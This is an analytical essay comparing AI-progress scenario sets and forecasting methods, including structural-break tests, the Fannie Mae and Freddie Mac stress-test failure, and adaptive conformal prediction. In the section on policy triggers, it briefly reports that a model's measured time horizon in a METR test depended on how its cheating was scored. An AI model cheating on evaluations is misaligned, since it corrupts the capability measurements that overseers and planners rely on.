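| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
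| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical. In all four classes, they assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly the same rates relative to one another as they do now. Eight variants relax that assumption. In one, "Forgetful AI", progress continues but AI still can't durably learn anything new after training, which also holds back its social skills.

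The team drew on published research and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A wider OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. For each class, the paper lists evidence on both sides. A stall is plausible because larger models may bring smaller gains, and because training in step-by-step reasoning may not help much outside mathematics and coding. But the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so five years without a useful new method would break sharply with the past. Continued progress is plausible because developers could probably run training 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, though electricity may start to run short around then. The evidence on acceleration was mixed. Some trials of coding assistants had found gains of 26% and 30%, but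 METR's trial found a loss of about 20%.

The specialists mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues" by 2030. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and they had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any class, and they assigned no probabilities.

### What the four classes assume about task length

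The paper also turns each class into a rule for METR's time horizon. The rules start from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes on software tasks and a doubling time of seven months. Applying them for 56 months gives the hours in the last column, which match the published figures.

| Class | Rule | Published figure for mid-2030 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4.6 |
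| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 57 |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 585 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than a month | about 90,000 |

A "day" in the published figures means 24 hours of work, so the 24 days of the "continues" class are about three and a half months of ordinary work. A planner who reads them as working days will underestimate the job by two thirds. Hobbs and colleagues also stop counting at one month, because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. The two fastest classes therefore look close together in the published figures, although their formulas give values more than a hundredfold apart.

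They call the 10% in the last rule "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the accelerated future would arrive in 2027. With a 3% reduction it would arrive in 2034, and with a constant doubling time in 2037.

The start of these paths can already be checked against events. The team used information up to October 2025. By May 2026, the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, well above the level at which progress was supposed to stall until 2030. METR's newer tasks had raised GPT-5's measured horizon to 214 minutes, but even double that is only about seven hours, still below 8.5.

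The faster classes were also too slow. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, both "continues" and "accelerates" give about 5.6 hours for May 2026, or just under nine hours if the starting point is the revised 214 minutes. METR's central estimate was at least 16 hours. The scenarios range from half a day's work to decades of work by 2030, but they barely differed over the first nine months, and the result was at or above the highest of them. All four rules begin with METR's long-run doubling time, even though METR had noted a faster pace since 2024.

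None of this rules out a stall, but the level of ability assumed in the stall scenario is out of date. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. Planners would then have to prepare for AI that can do days or weeks of work unaided but is no longer improving.

### From 25 drivers to five storylines

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, based its scenarios on the causes of change instead of sorting them by speed. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion.

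The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 developments that could alter major policy or investment decisions. Its staff kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. For example, they dropped a global recession because it would affect AI mainly by cutting investment, and they dropped job losses because those depend on what AI can do. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

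Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Ruling out one combination of answers to any two questions removes a quarter of the sets, or 128. For instance, the staff ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would race so hard for anything less. They grouped the remaining sets into about ten storylines and revised these with comments from 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry.

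The number of storylines of a given kind is not a measure of how likely that kind is. The staff omitted futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible choice for a stress test, but a reader who skims the set could conclude that misuse is almost certain.

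Yes-or-no questions also hide changes of pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before would count as a "no", the same as no change at all. The original list of 25 included a very sudden take-off, from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but the staff didn't keep it among the nine.

The scenarios differ less in computing power than one might expect. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the plateau and 3.5-fold in the take-off, and growth then slows in every scenario, apart from bursts tied to particular events. Both initial rates are below the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI had measured. The Centre chose lower rates because limits on power, chips and data might cap a training run at about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Growth from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 to that cap would average only about 2.5-fold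 a year. This is a defensible baseline, but anyone who wants to test a plan against computing power that keeps growing at its old rate will have to write that scenario themselves.

### Three speeds with probabilities

In *Preparing for the Age of AI*, Germany's appliedAI Institute estimated on 6 August 2026 that AI progress had a 5% chance of plateauing over the next 36 months, a 50% chance of continuing at the recent pace and a 45% chance of accelerating.

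The Institute bases these figures on four drivers: new model designs, the reliability of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and humanoid robots. It follows several signals for each, such as benchmark scores or the number of robots sold. AI tools gather and interpret the news, and the Institute's experts review the result. The Institute then uses judgement to turn the signals into probabilities, giving reasons rather than a calculation.

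The Institute also lists events that would make it revise its probabilities. For example, it would give acceleration a higher probability if AI agents passed 90% on three named benchmarks at once. Publishing such a list in advance is good practice because it makes inconvenient news harder to explain away. But some of the triggers are vague. One is that several AI companies report that AI writes most of their research code. The Institute cites press reports that AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Either the event has happened and the 45% includes it, or "research code" means something narrower. Readers can't tell which, so they don't know what news should prompt the next revision.

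Some readings are also out of date. The Institute uses METR's seven-month doubling time to project that AI will work alone for two weeks by 2029. Two working weeks are 80 hours, only 2.3 doublings from the 16 hours METR had estimated in May. Even at the seven-month pace, AI would reach 80 hours around September 2027.

The Institute defends the 5% partly by saying that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation. Some of the OECD's specialists had called a stall plausible, but this is compatible with the Institute's claim, since calling a stall plausible is not the same as predicting one. They also spoke before the rapid gains of early 2026. The two sets may therefore differ less over the evidence than over whether a 5% chance warrants its own scenario. The Institute did keep the plateau in its set, as a lower bound.

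The probabilities are prominent, but most of the Institute's advice does not depend on them. Of the 33 measures it proposes for European governments, 20 make sense in every scenario, including centres of AI expertise for public administration. Another eight make sense unless progress reaches a plateau. Only five depend on acceleration, including emergency plans for tax revenue and for sudden mass unemployment. Raising the probability of acceleration from 45% to 60% would strengthen the case for those five and leave the rest of the list unchanged.

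### What expert panels forecast

The appliedAI figures reflect one organisation's views. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of regular surveys about AI with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In its first round, in summer 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In the slow scenario, it remains a useful assistant. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

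These look like probabilities, and the Institute first reported them that way. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey actually asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the result in those terms. An expert who was certain that the panel would split evenly over whether progress had been rapid would answer 50%. So would an expert who thought it equally likely that everyone or no one would call it rapid. But the second expert sees an even chance of an unmistakably transformed world, while the first sees none.

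The "best match" wording also broadens the scenarios, since a complete stall would count as slow progress and superintelligence as rapid progress. The 28% for slow progress therefore can't be compared directly with the appliedAI Institute's 5% for a plateau, nor the 23% for rapid progress with the Institute's 45%. The Institute also made its forecast about a year later, for a period that ends more than a year sooner.

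Averages also hide how much the panel disagrees. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), differences between experts account for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

One of the panel's forecasts has already met its test. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. That was ten months after Murphy and colleagues' report. The experts were on the right side of even odds,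 but their timing was a long way out. If the risk of the event is the same every month, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies only about a 5% chance in the first ten months:

1 − 0.4^(10/182) ≈ 0.05

Here 182 is the number of months from the report to the deadline. One surprise of this size is weak evidence about a panel that answers dozens of questions, because some of its forecasts will turn out badly by chance. But it shows how a forecast with a distant deadline can come true and still leave planners unprepared.

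The panel is surveyed in rounds, which makes it more useful than a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that repeated a question from the first and added one about METR's time horizon, so the Institute can follow how views shift as results come in. Another round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the probability of various harms given a particular scenario of AI progress. A planner can use these answers without accepting the panel's view of how likely the scenario is.

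Two smaller exercises came closer to the question of a sudden change of pace. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether automated AI research might compress years of progress into months. Some experts expect enormous economic effects and others doubt it, so the study was designed to find out where they disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. METR later estimated a doubling of pace at Anthropic, which turns two years of progress into one, a much milder acceleration than the one studied in the pilot.

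The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paired four scenarios for 2030 with forecasts from a workshop of about 20 people. Only five or six of them answered each question on average, so one person's change of mind can move the median. The organisers advise against treating the figures as authoritative.

### Triggers for changing course

In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve a plan, instead of arguing over exact dates. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a crisis is plausible, would have grave consequences and needs preparation. The review recommends that government agencies treat the early arrival of very capable AI in the same way.

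Sarma and colleagues would then decide in advance which observations should make an agency reconsider each policy. Safety measures should respond to changes in what AI can do, while help for workers can wait until there are effects on jobs and wages. Funding for innovation should continue regardless of beliefs about AI timelines.

One of their proposed triggers is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Whether a model meets this trigger can depend on how it is tested. In METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was either less than two working days or nearly seven working weeks, depending on how METR scored cheating. An agency that adopts this trigger has to decide beforehand what success rate to require, what kind of project to use and how to treat cheating, or it will end up arguing about these when it needs to act.

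The review itself raises a subtler problem with its other example, AI automating more than half of AI research. If new ideas are getting harder to find, companies may need more automation just to maintain the same pace of progress, so crossing that threshold would not be a sign of acceleration. The companies also own the relevant data and have commercial reasons to keep them private.

The review's call for independent tests of influential models is easier to follow for some forecasts than for others. Titotal could find errors in the *AI 2027* model because the AI Futures Project had published its code. Nobody can rerun a storyline, though outsiders can check its assumptions. The OECD's task-length rules are specific enough for anyone to compare them with METR's data.

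Sarma and colleagues also explain why officials so often ignore forecasts. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help if they need to know whether a given policy would change that chance. Forecasts would be more useful if they compared the likely course of AI under different policies. LEAP's conditional questions come closer to this, but they condition on the speed of AI progress, which most governments can't choose.

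### Planning with and without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave out probabilities because they think the evidence can't support them. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it because it wants policymakers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions that lead there, without first asking which is most likely. The 1980 oil forecast, which missed because its experts concentrated on one of their twelve scenarios, is a good argument for this view.

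An agency with a limited budget still has to choose which preparations to fund. Suppose one costs €10 million and would save €100 million if AI progress accelerated. It is worth funding if the probability of acceleration is above 10%. The appliedAI Institute's estimate is 45%, and the preparation would still be worth funding if the right figure were 20%. Knowing only that acceleration is "plausible" isn't enough to decide, because the word covers both 2% and 40%. An agency that splits its money equally between the OECD's four classes is still relying on probabilities, because it is acting much as if each class had a 25% chance.

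A rough probability is enough when it is far from the break-even point. If the same preparation would save only €20 million, the break-even point is 50%, and an estimate of 45% helps only if it is accurate to within a few points. Nothing in the record of AI forecasting suggests that anyone can be that accurate.

Probabilities should also make forecasters accountable, but only if people can later agree on which scenario occurred. The appliedAI Institute says that exactly one of its three scenarios will fit best, and it gives numerical markers for single drivers. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, a score near 90% corresponds to continued pace and one above 95% to acceleration. For humanoid robots, the markers are 50,000 and 100,000 a year. But the institute gives no rule for combining the markers. If AI passed the higher one for software and only the lower one for robots,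 fair-minded judges could disagree in 2029 about which of the institute's two likeliest scenarios came true. LEAP avoids this problem by letting its panel vote, but that creates the confusion over what its percentages mean. The OECD's scenarios are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they have no probabilities.

Scenarios without probabilities therefore work well for finding a plan's weak points, and adding probabilities may even do harm if it leads people to skip the unlikely cases. Probabilities become useful at the next step, when an agency compares expensive measures that would help in different futures. The agency then needs to know when someone last revised them, because a figure from the autumn of 2025 was out of date by the following summer.

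### Whether capability is the right thing to sort by

The OECD and the appliedAI Institute both sort their scenarios by how fast AI improves. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They published on 10 November 2026, the same day as the AI Futures Project's shortened forecasts. They accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence.

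Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against this kind of view. Regulation, liability rules and the slow reorganisation of work delay the adoption of new technologies. Electricity, for example, took decades to raise productivity measurably. A study of Danish workers found that AI had little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. On the other side, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and much more capable systems might remove some obstacles by adapting to each workplace, though evidence from today's AI can't settle whether they would.

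Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The Navier–Stokes result fits this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. If they are right, a planner who reads the OECD's "accelerates" class as a description of the 2030 economy will expect too much change too soon, even if every capability score proves correct.

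The appliedAI Institute partly agrees. It defines its scenarios by the speed of technical progress alone and treats adoption as a consequence, but it also calls the gap between what AI can do and what organisations achieve with it the central determinant of AI's impact. If so, its three scenarios leave out the variable that matters most. Varying both how fast AI improves and how fast institutions change would cover more possibilities. One scenario would then combine rapid progress with slow institutional change, which is the case Kapoor and colleagues' advice largely addresses. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

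Their argument matters more for some plans than for others. A labour ministry deciding when to expand retraining should watch how employers reorganise, and it may have years even if AI improves very quickly. A cyber-defence agency doesn't have that time, because an attacker can use a new capability long before most companies and public offices adopt it.

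## What stress tests can detect when the process itself changes

Planners need to know how far to trust the range around a trend. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 14 points a year, with a standard error of 2 points on that rate. If the rate holds, the index gains 28 points in two years. Any error in the rate doubles over two years, so the standard error of the gain is 4 points and the 90% range is about 21 to 35 points.

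If the rate doubles after the first year, the index gains 14 points in the first year and 28 in the second, for a total of 42. That is well above the range. A longer record of the old rate would not have helped. Halving the standard error would have narrowed the range to 25–31 and left the outcome further outside it.

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the rate changes at the start of each year. The chance that it stays the same for both years is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the range of 21 to 35 applies only in that case. Even then, the range misses one outcome in ten, so the forecast has about a 51% chance of succeeding for the reasons the forecaster gave. Some outcomes after a change would also fall inside the range by luck.

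A sensitivity test that varies the rate within its own 90% range, from 10.7 to 17.3 points a year, just reproduces the range of 21 to 35. A stress test that doubles the rate after a year gives 42, so planners can see how a doubling would affect them. The test doesn't measure how likely a doubling is, and planners need new data to find out whether one has begun.

### Why breaks defeat good models

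Castle, Clements and Hendry blame most forecast failures on a shift in the average. In the example, the average yearly gain shifts:

average error in each year's forecast = 28 − 14 = 14 points

Re-estimating the model reduces this error only slowly. Suppose the forecaster has six years of data from before the change and averages all the yearly gains. The estimated rate is 16 points after one year at the new pace, 18.7 after three years and 21 after six. A forecaster who expected each year's gain to match the previous year's would be right on average after one year at the new pace, but that rule fits the older data worse and carries each year's noise into the next forecast.

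### How tests find a break

The makers of EViews, a statistics program, trace formal break tests back to Gregory Chow, who in 1960 tested for a change at a date known in advance. Chow's test compares one line fitted to all the data with separate lines for the periods before and after that date:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − 2q)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and S₂ the sum around the two separate lines. There are n observations, and each line has q parameters. The test checks whether two lines fit better than one by more than chance would explain.

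Forecasters rarely know the date of a break. Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed calculating F for every possible date and keeping the largest value, which then has to pass a higher threshold. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the theory to several breaks. A computer searches for the set of dates that leaves the smallest total error, and the analyst tests whether one more break would improve the fit enough to justify adding it.

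In their review *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) warn against using that step-by-step procedure mechanically, because it sometimes stops too early. A test for one break can also lose much of its power when there are two. The hardest case is a series that changes and then returns to its old behaviour. AI progress would follow this pattern if reinforcement learning sped it up for two years and the effect then faded, as some forecasters expect.

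### Why short series reveal breaks late

Most econometric break tests exclude dates near the start and end of the data, because a line fitted to a handful of points is unreliable. If a test covers only the middle 70% of a four-year record, it can't place a break in the last seven months, the period forecasters care about most.

Andrews's *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* describes a method that can work with a single observation after the suspected change. It can show that the newest reading doesn't fit the old pattern, but one reading can't show whether the rate has changed for good, since a one-time jump or a measurement error could produce the same number.

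The size of the change matters as much as its date. In the example, if yearly gains have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, a six-year average has a standard error of 2 points. A forecaster who knows exactly when the rate doubled, from 14 points a year to 28, then has roughly an even chance of a statistically significant result after one year. If the rate rises by only half, to 21 points, reaching the same chance takes five years. More frequent readings shorten the wait if their errors are independent, but AI companies release only a few record-setting models a year.

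Longer series can have the same problem. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, discuss a rise in US productivity growth that other economists had called the defining economic event of the decade. Growth appeared to rise by 1.1 percentage points at the end of 1995, but a formal test on 136 quarters of data could not reject steady growth, even at the lenient 10% level. They also mention shifts in US monetary policy that some researchers consider economically important, although a standard test would detect shifts of that size less than a quarter of the time.

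The new rate can still be hard to estimate after a break is found. If the analyst dates the break too early, the estimate includes some data from the old period, which pull it towards the old rate. Elliott and Müller calculate that an interval labelled 95% can then miss the true new value almost 30% of the time. Testing for a break first, and using only the later data if the test finds one, makes the problem worse. Their own method corrects it, with a modest trade-off when the evidence for a break is strong.

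A test that finds no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the pace of AI progress has stayed the same. A forecaster who waits for a significant result before revising a forecast may wait through most of the period it was meant to cover.

### Forecasts that change what people do

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a change in policy can make a model fail, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. A statistical relationship, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, reflects how people behave under the policies they expect. Past data seemed to show that a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. But if a government tries this, workers and companies come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour, so the old relationship no longer holds.

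The same argument applies to AI forecasts. The index rose by 14 points a year while investors, companies and governments held certain beliefs about AI, and a forecast that changes those beliefs can change the rate. Suppose governments tighten their rules when a published two-year forecast exceeds 20 points, and this reduces the actual gain by half a point for each point above 20. If a forecaster publishes the trend's 28 points, the actual gain is only 24. If the forecaster instead publishes 25.3, the tighter rules remove about 2.7 points from the trend, and the gain matches the forecast.

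If the forecast attracts investment instead, and each forecast point above 20 adds half a point to the result, publishing a forecast of 28 leads to a result of 32. Only a forecast of 36 comes true. A forecaster who doesn't know which reaction will be stronger can't choose between 25.3 and 36, and the historical trend supports neither number.

The critique shows that a relationship may change when policy does, but economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. A small reaction would barely affect a forecast six months ahead, because companies have already ordered the chips they will use. Reactions could affect a forecast several years ahead more, because governments have time to pass laws and investors to pay for new data centres.

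Forecasters can exclude some reactions to their forecasts by assumption, as the AI Futures Project did when it forecast what would happen without a substantial deliberate slowdown. This makes the forecast easier to interpret, but it doesn't exclude the extra investment that an alarming or exciting date might attract. It also gives a government considering a slowdown no forecast of what the slowdown would achieve.

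### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A US regulator ran a stress test for years while the process it modeled changed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages by mid-2008. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO spent almost a decade developing the test. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

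Both companies passed the test comfortably in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated those estimates. To separate faults in the model from unexpected economic conditions, the researchers gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The model still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%. The true rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

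Correct inputs could not make the forecast accurate because the relationship between debt and default had changed. In the data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90% of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the estimate was 16 times. Varying house prices in the old model would not have revealed this change, since every run used the old relationship.

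The researchers then re-estimated the model each quarter using the previous seven years of data, which cut its errors during the housing crash by about half. They also tried adding information such as local unemployment and borrowers' credit scores. The table shows the results under OFHEO's scenario for house prices. Losses are expressed as a share of the outstanding loans, and the law required capital of at least 0.45% against guarantees.

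| Version of the model | Estimated loss when the government took control | When the estimate passed 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more information | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

Re-estimation would have given warning about nine months earlier, which would have been valuable, but house prices would already have begun to fall.

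The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by 18%. It also assumed prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters, although new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. With the actual path of prices and the fullest version of the model, the shortfall would have appeared about two years before the collapse. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because capital rules strict enough to cover any imaginable crash might cost more than they are worth.

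Even the improved versions failed to detect the problem because of another assumption. The test covered only loans that the companies already held and assumed they would make no new ones. Yet more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The method implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. OFHEO had considered including future loans, but a government review in 2002 advised against it because any assumption about them would be speculative.

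OFHEO had legal and political reasons not to update the test. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any important change would have needed a cumbersome public procedure. The companies it regulated also spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget.

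The AI Futures Project also published its *AI 2027* model, but could correct mistakes in it at any time. A government that writes an AI forecast into regulation could easily end up in OFHEO's position, with a public model that is hard to revise.

### Allowing for a break before it comes

Forecasters can build the chance of a break into the range. In the example, suppose again that there is a 25% chance of a change at the start of each year, equally likely to double or halve the rate. The 90% range for the two-year gain then runs from about 13 to 59 points, more than three times as wide as the original range. With a 10% chance, it runs from about 17 to 47.

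The wider range better reflects the uncertainty, but its upper end moves by 12 points depending on a probability that nobody can measure well. Epoch AI and METR have found two changes of pace in about five years of data. If both are real and such changes happen at random, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one every fourteen years to more than one a year. The size of the changes is even harder to estimate from two cases.

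Averaging over several model forms also widens a range. It would have helped the oil forecasters of 1980 if they had also averaged over their scenarios. But the result depends on which forms are included and how they are weighted. The straight line and the three accelerating curves fitted to Epoch AI's recent pace average about 148 points after five years, but 115 if the hyperbola is excluded. None of the four reaches 42 points after two years, so even their full spread would have missed a doubling after the first year.

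### Adapting faster after a break

A forecaster can also drop the old data once the pace seems to have changed. Boot and Pick (2019) explain in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* that this removes the error caused by the old rate but can make the forecast worse, because fewer observations mean more noise. They find that forecasters do better to ignore small breaks, and that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting are much rarer in economic data than standard tests suggest.

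Suppose the forecaster has six years of data from before a change and one year from after it, with the same scatter of 4.9 points. Using only the new year gives a more accurate estimate on average if the rate has changed by more than about 5.3 points. A doubling is well above that threshold, but an increase from 14 to 18 is below it, so in that case the forecaster would do better to keep all seven years, even knowing that the rate had changed.

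Ordinary conformal prediction builds a range from the size of a model's past errors. If 90% of those errors were smaller than 5 points, the next 90% range is the forecast plus or minus 5. This works with almost any model, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a structural break violates that condition. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the width of the range after each forecast, depending on whether the range contained the outcome.

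Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a simple correction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the share of misses the forecaster will accept, such as 0.10, and αₜ is the share used to set the current range. The term errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With γ at 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

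Gibbs and Candès tested this on daily stock-market volatility, including that of Fannie Mae's shares in 2008. Ranges with a fixed α failed badly during the crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their 90% target. They show four stocks in detail, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

They also prove that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, whatever process generates the data. When α and the starting value are both 0.10, the guarantee after T forecasts is

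|share of misses − 0.10| ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT)

With γ at 0.005, it takes 3,620 forecasts to guarantee staying within 5 percentage points of the target. That is more than 14 years of trading days, or about 300 years of monthly readings of an AI index. This is a worst case, and the method usually does better. Raising γ to 0.1 cuts the requirement to 200 forecasts, which is still almost 17 years of monthly readings. But then two misses in a row push αₜ below zero, and the forecast range becomes infinitely wide.

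Long-range forecasts make the shortage of feedback worse. A forecaster who predicts the index two years ahead has to wait two years to learn whether the first range was wide enough. The guarantee also covers only how often the ranges miss, so nine infinitely wide ranges and one empty one would meet a 90% target exactly.

Later methods react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and adapts when the size of the shifts changes, even if that size isn't known beforehand. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, point out that most such methods keep errors calculated from outdated versions of the model. Their method recalculates all the recent errors whenever a new observation arrives, which made its ranges up to about 30%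 narrower in tests. Their shortcut for doing this works only for certain kinds of model, and the method still needs observations from after the break.

### Judging plans by where they fail

Planners can avoid some of these problems by testing the plan instead of perfecting the forecast. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts run a plan through many simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* recommends the method for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the right model or on how likely future events are.

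Suppose an agency's plan works as long as the index gains no more than 40 points in two years. If the rate changes once, after s years, and is then k times as high, the gain is

gain = 14 × (s + k × (2 − s))

The plan fails when the gain exceeds 40, which gives a boundary for each possible date:

| When the rate changes | The plan fails if the new rate is more than |
|---|---|
| At once | 1.4 times the old one |
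| After 6 months | 1.6 times |
| After 12 months | 1.9 times |
| After 18 months | 2.7 times |

The plan fails if a doubling, which is about what METR estimated at Anthropic, begins in the first 13 months. The agency can then look for a version of the plan that still works if the doubling happens that early, or decide in advance at what index reading it will switch to a faster plan.

The method also has drawbacks. A plan that works in almost every future may be more expensive in the most likely one, and the agency still has to decide how much that protection is worth. The simulation can produce only the futures its designers made possible. For example, the table above allows a single change of rate, so it leaves out a pace that keeps rising. Filtering simulated runs against new data, as the AI Futures Project did in November, has the same limit.

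### Changes that planners can and can't name

Planners can name several changes that would alter the pace of AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, a binding international limit on training, or AI systems that take over most AI research. They can add each one to a model, with a date and a size, and see its effect. The main danger is making the change too mild, as OFHEO did with house prices. Planners may also leave out a change because it is hard to model, as happened with new mortgages.

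Other changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models, may have no name until they happen. A plan can still survive an unforeseen change if only the change's effect on the index matters. The agency's plan fails if the index gains 42 points, whether because of a new training method, a surge of investment or something else.

That protection ends when the meaning of the index changes. Companies might train their models so heavily on the benchmarks that scores rise without much gain in useful ability. Or AI might become far better at long, open-ended work while scores on short tasks barely move. In either case, the index could stay inside its range while the plan built on it failed. OFHEO had a similar problem, because the size of a loan relative to the home's price came to signal a much greater risk than it had when OFHEO built its model. OFHEO could have detected this by re-estimating the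 model with the default records. To detect a similar change in AI, an agency would need records of how AI performs in real work as well as benchmark scores.
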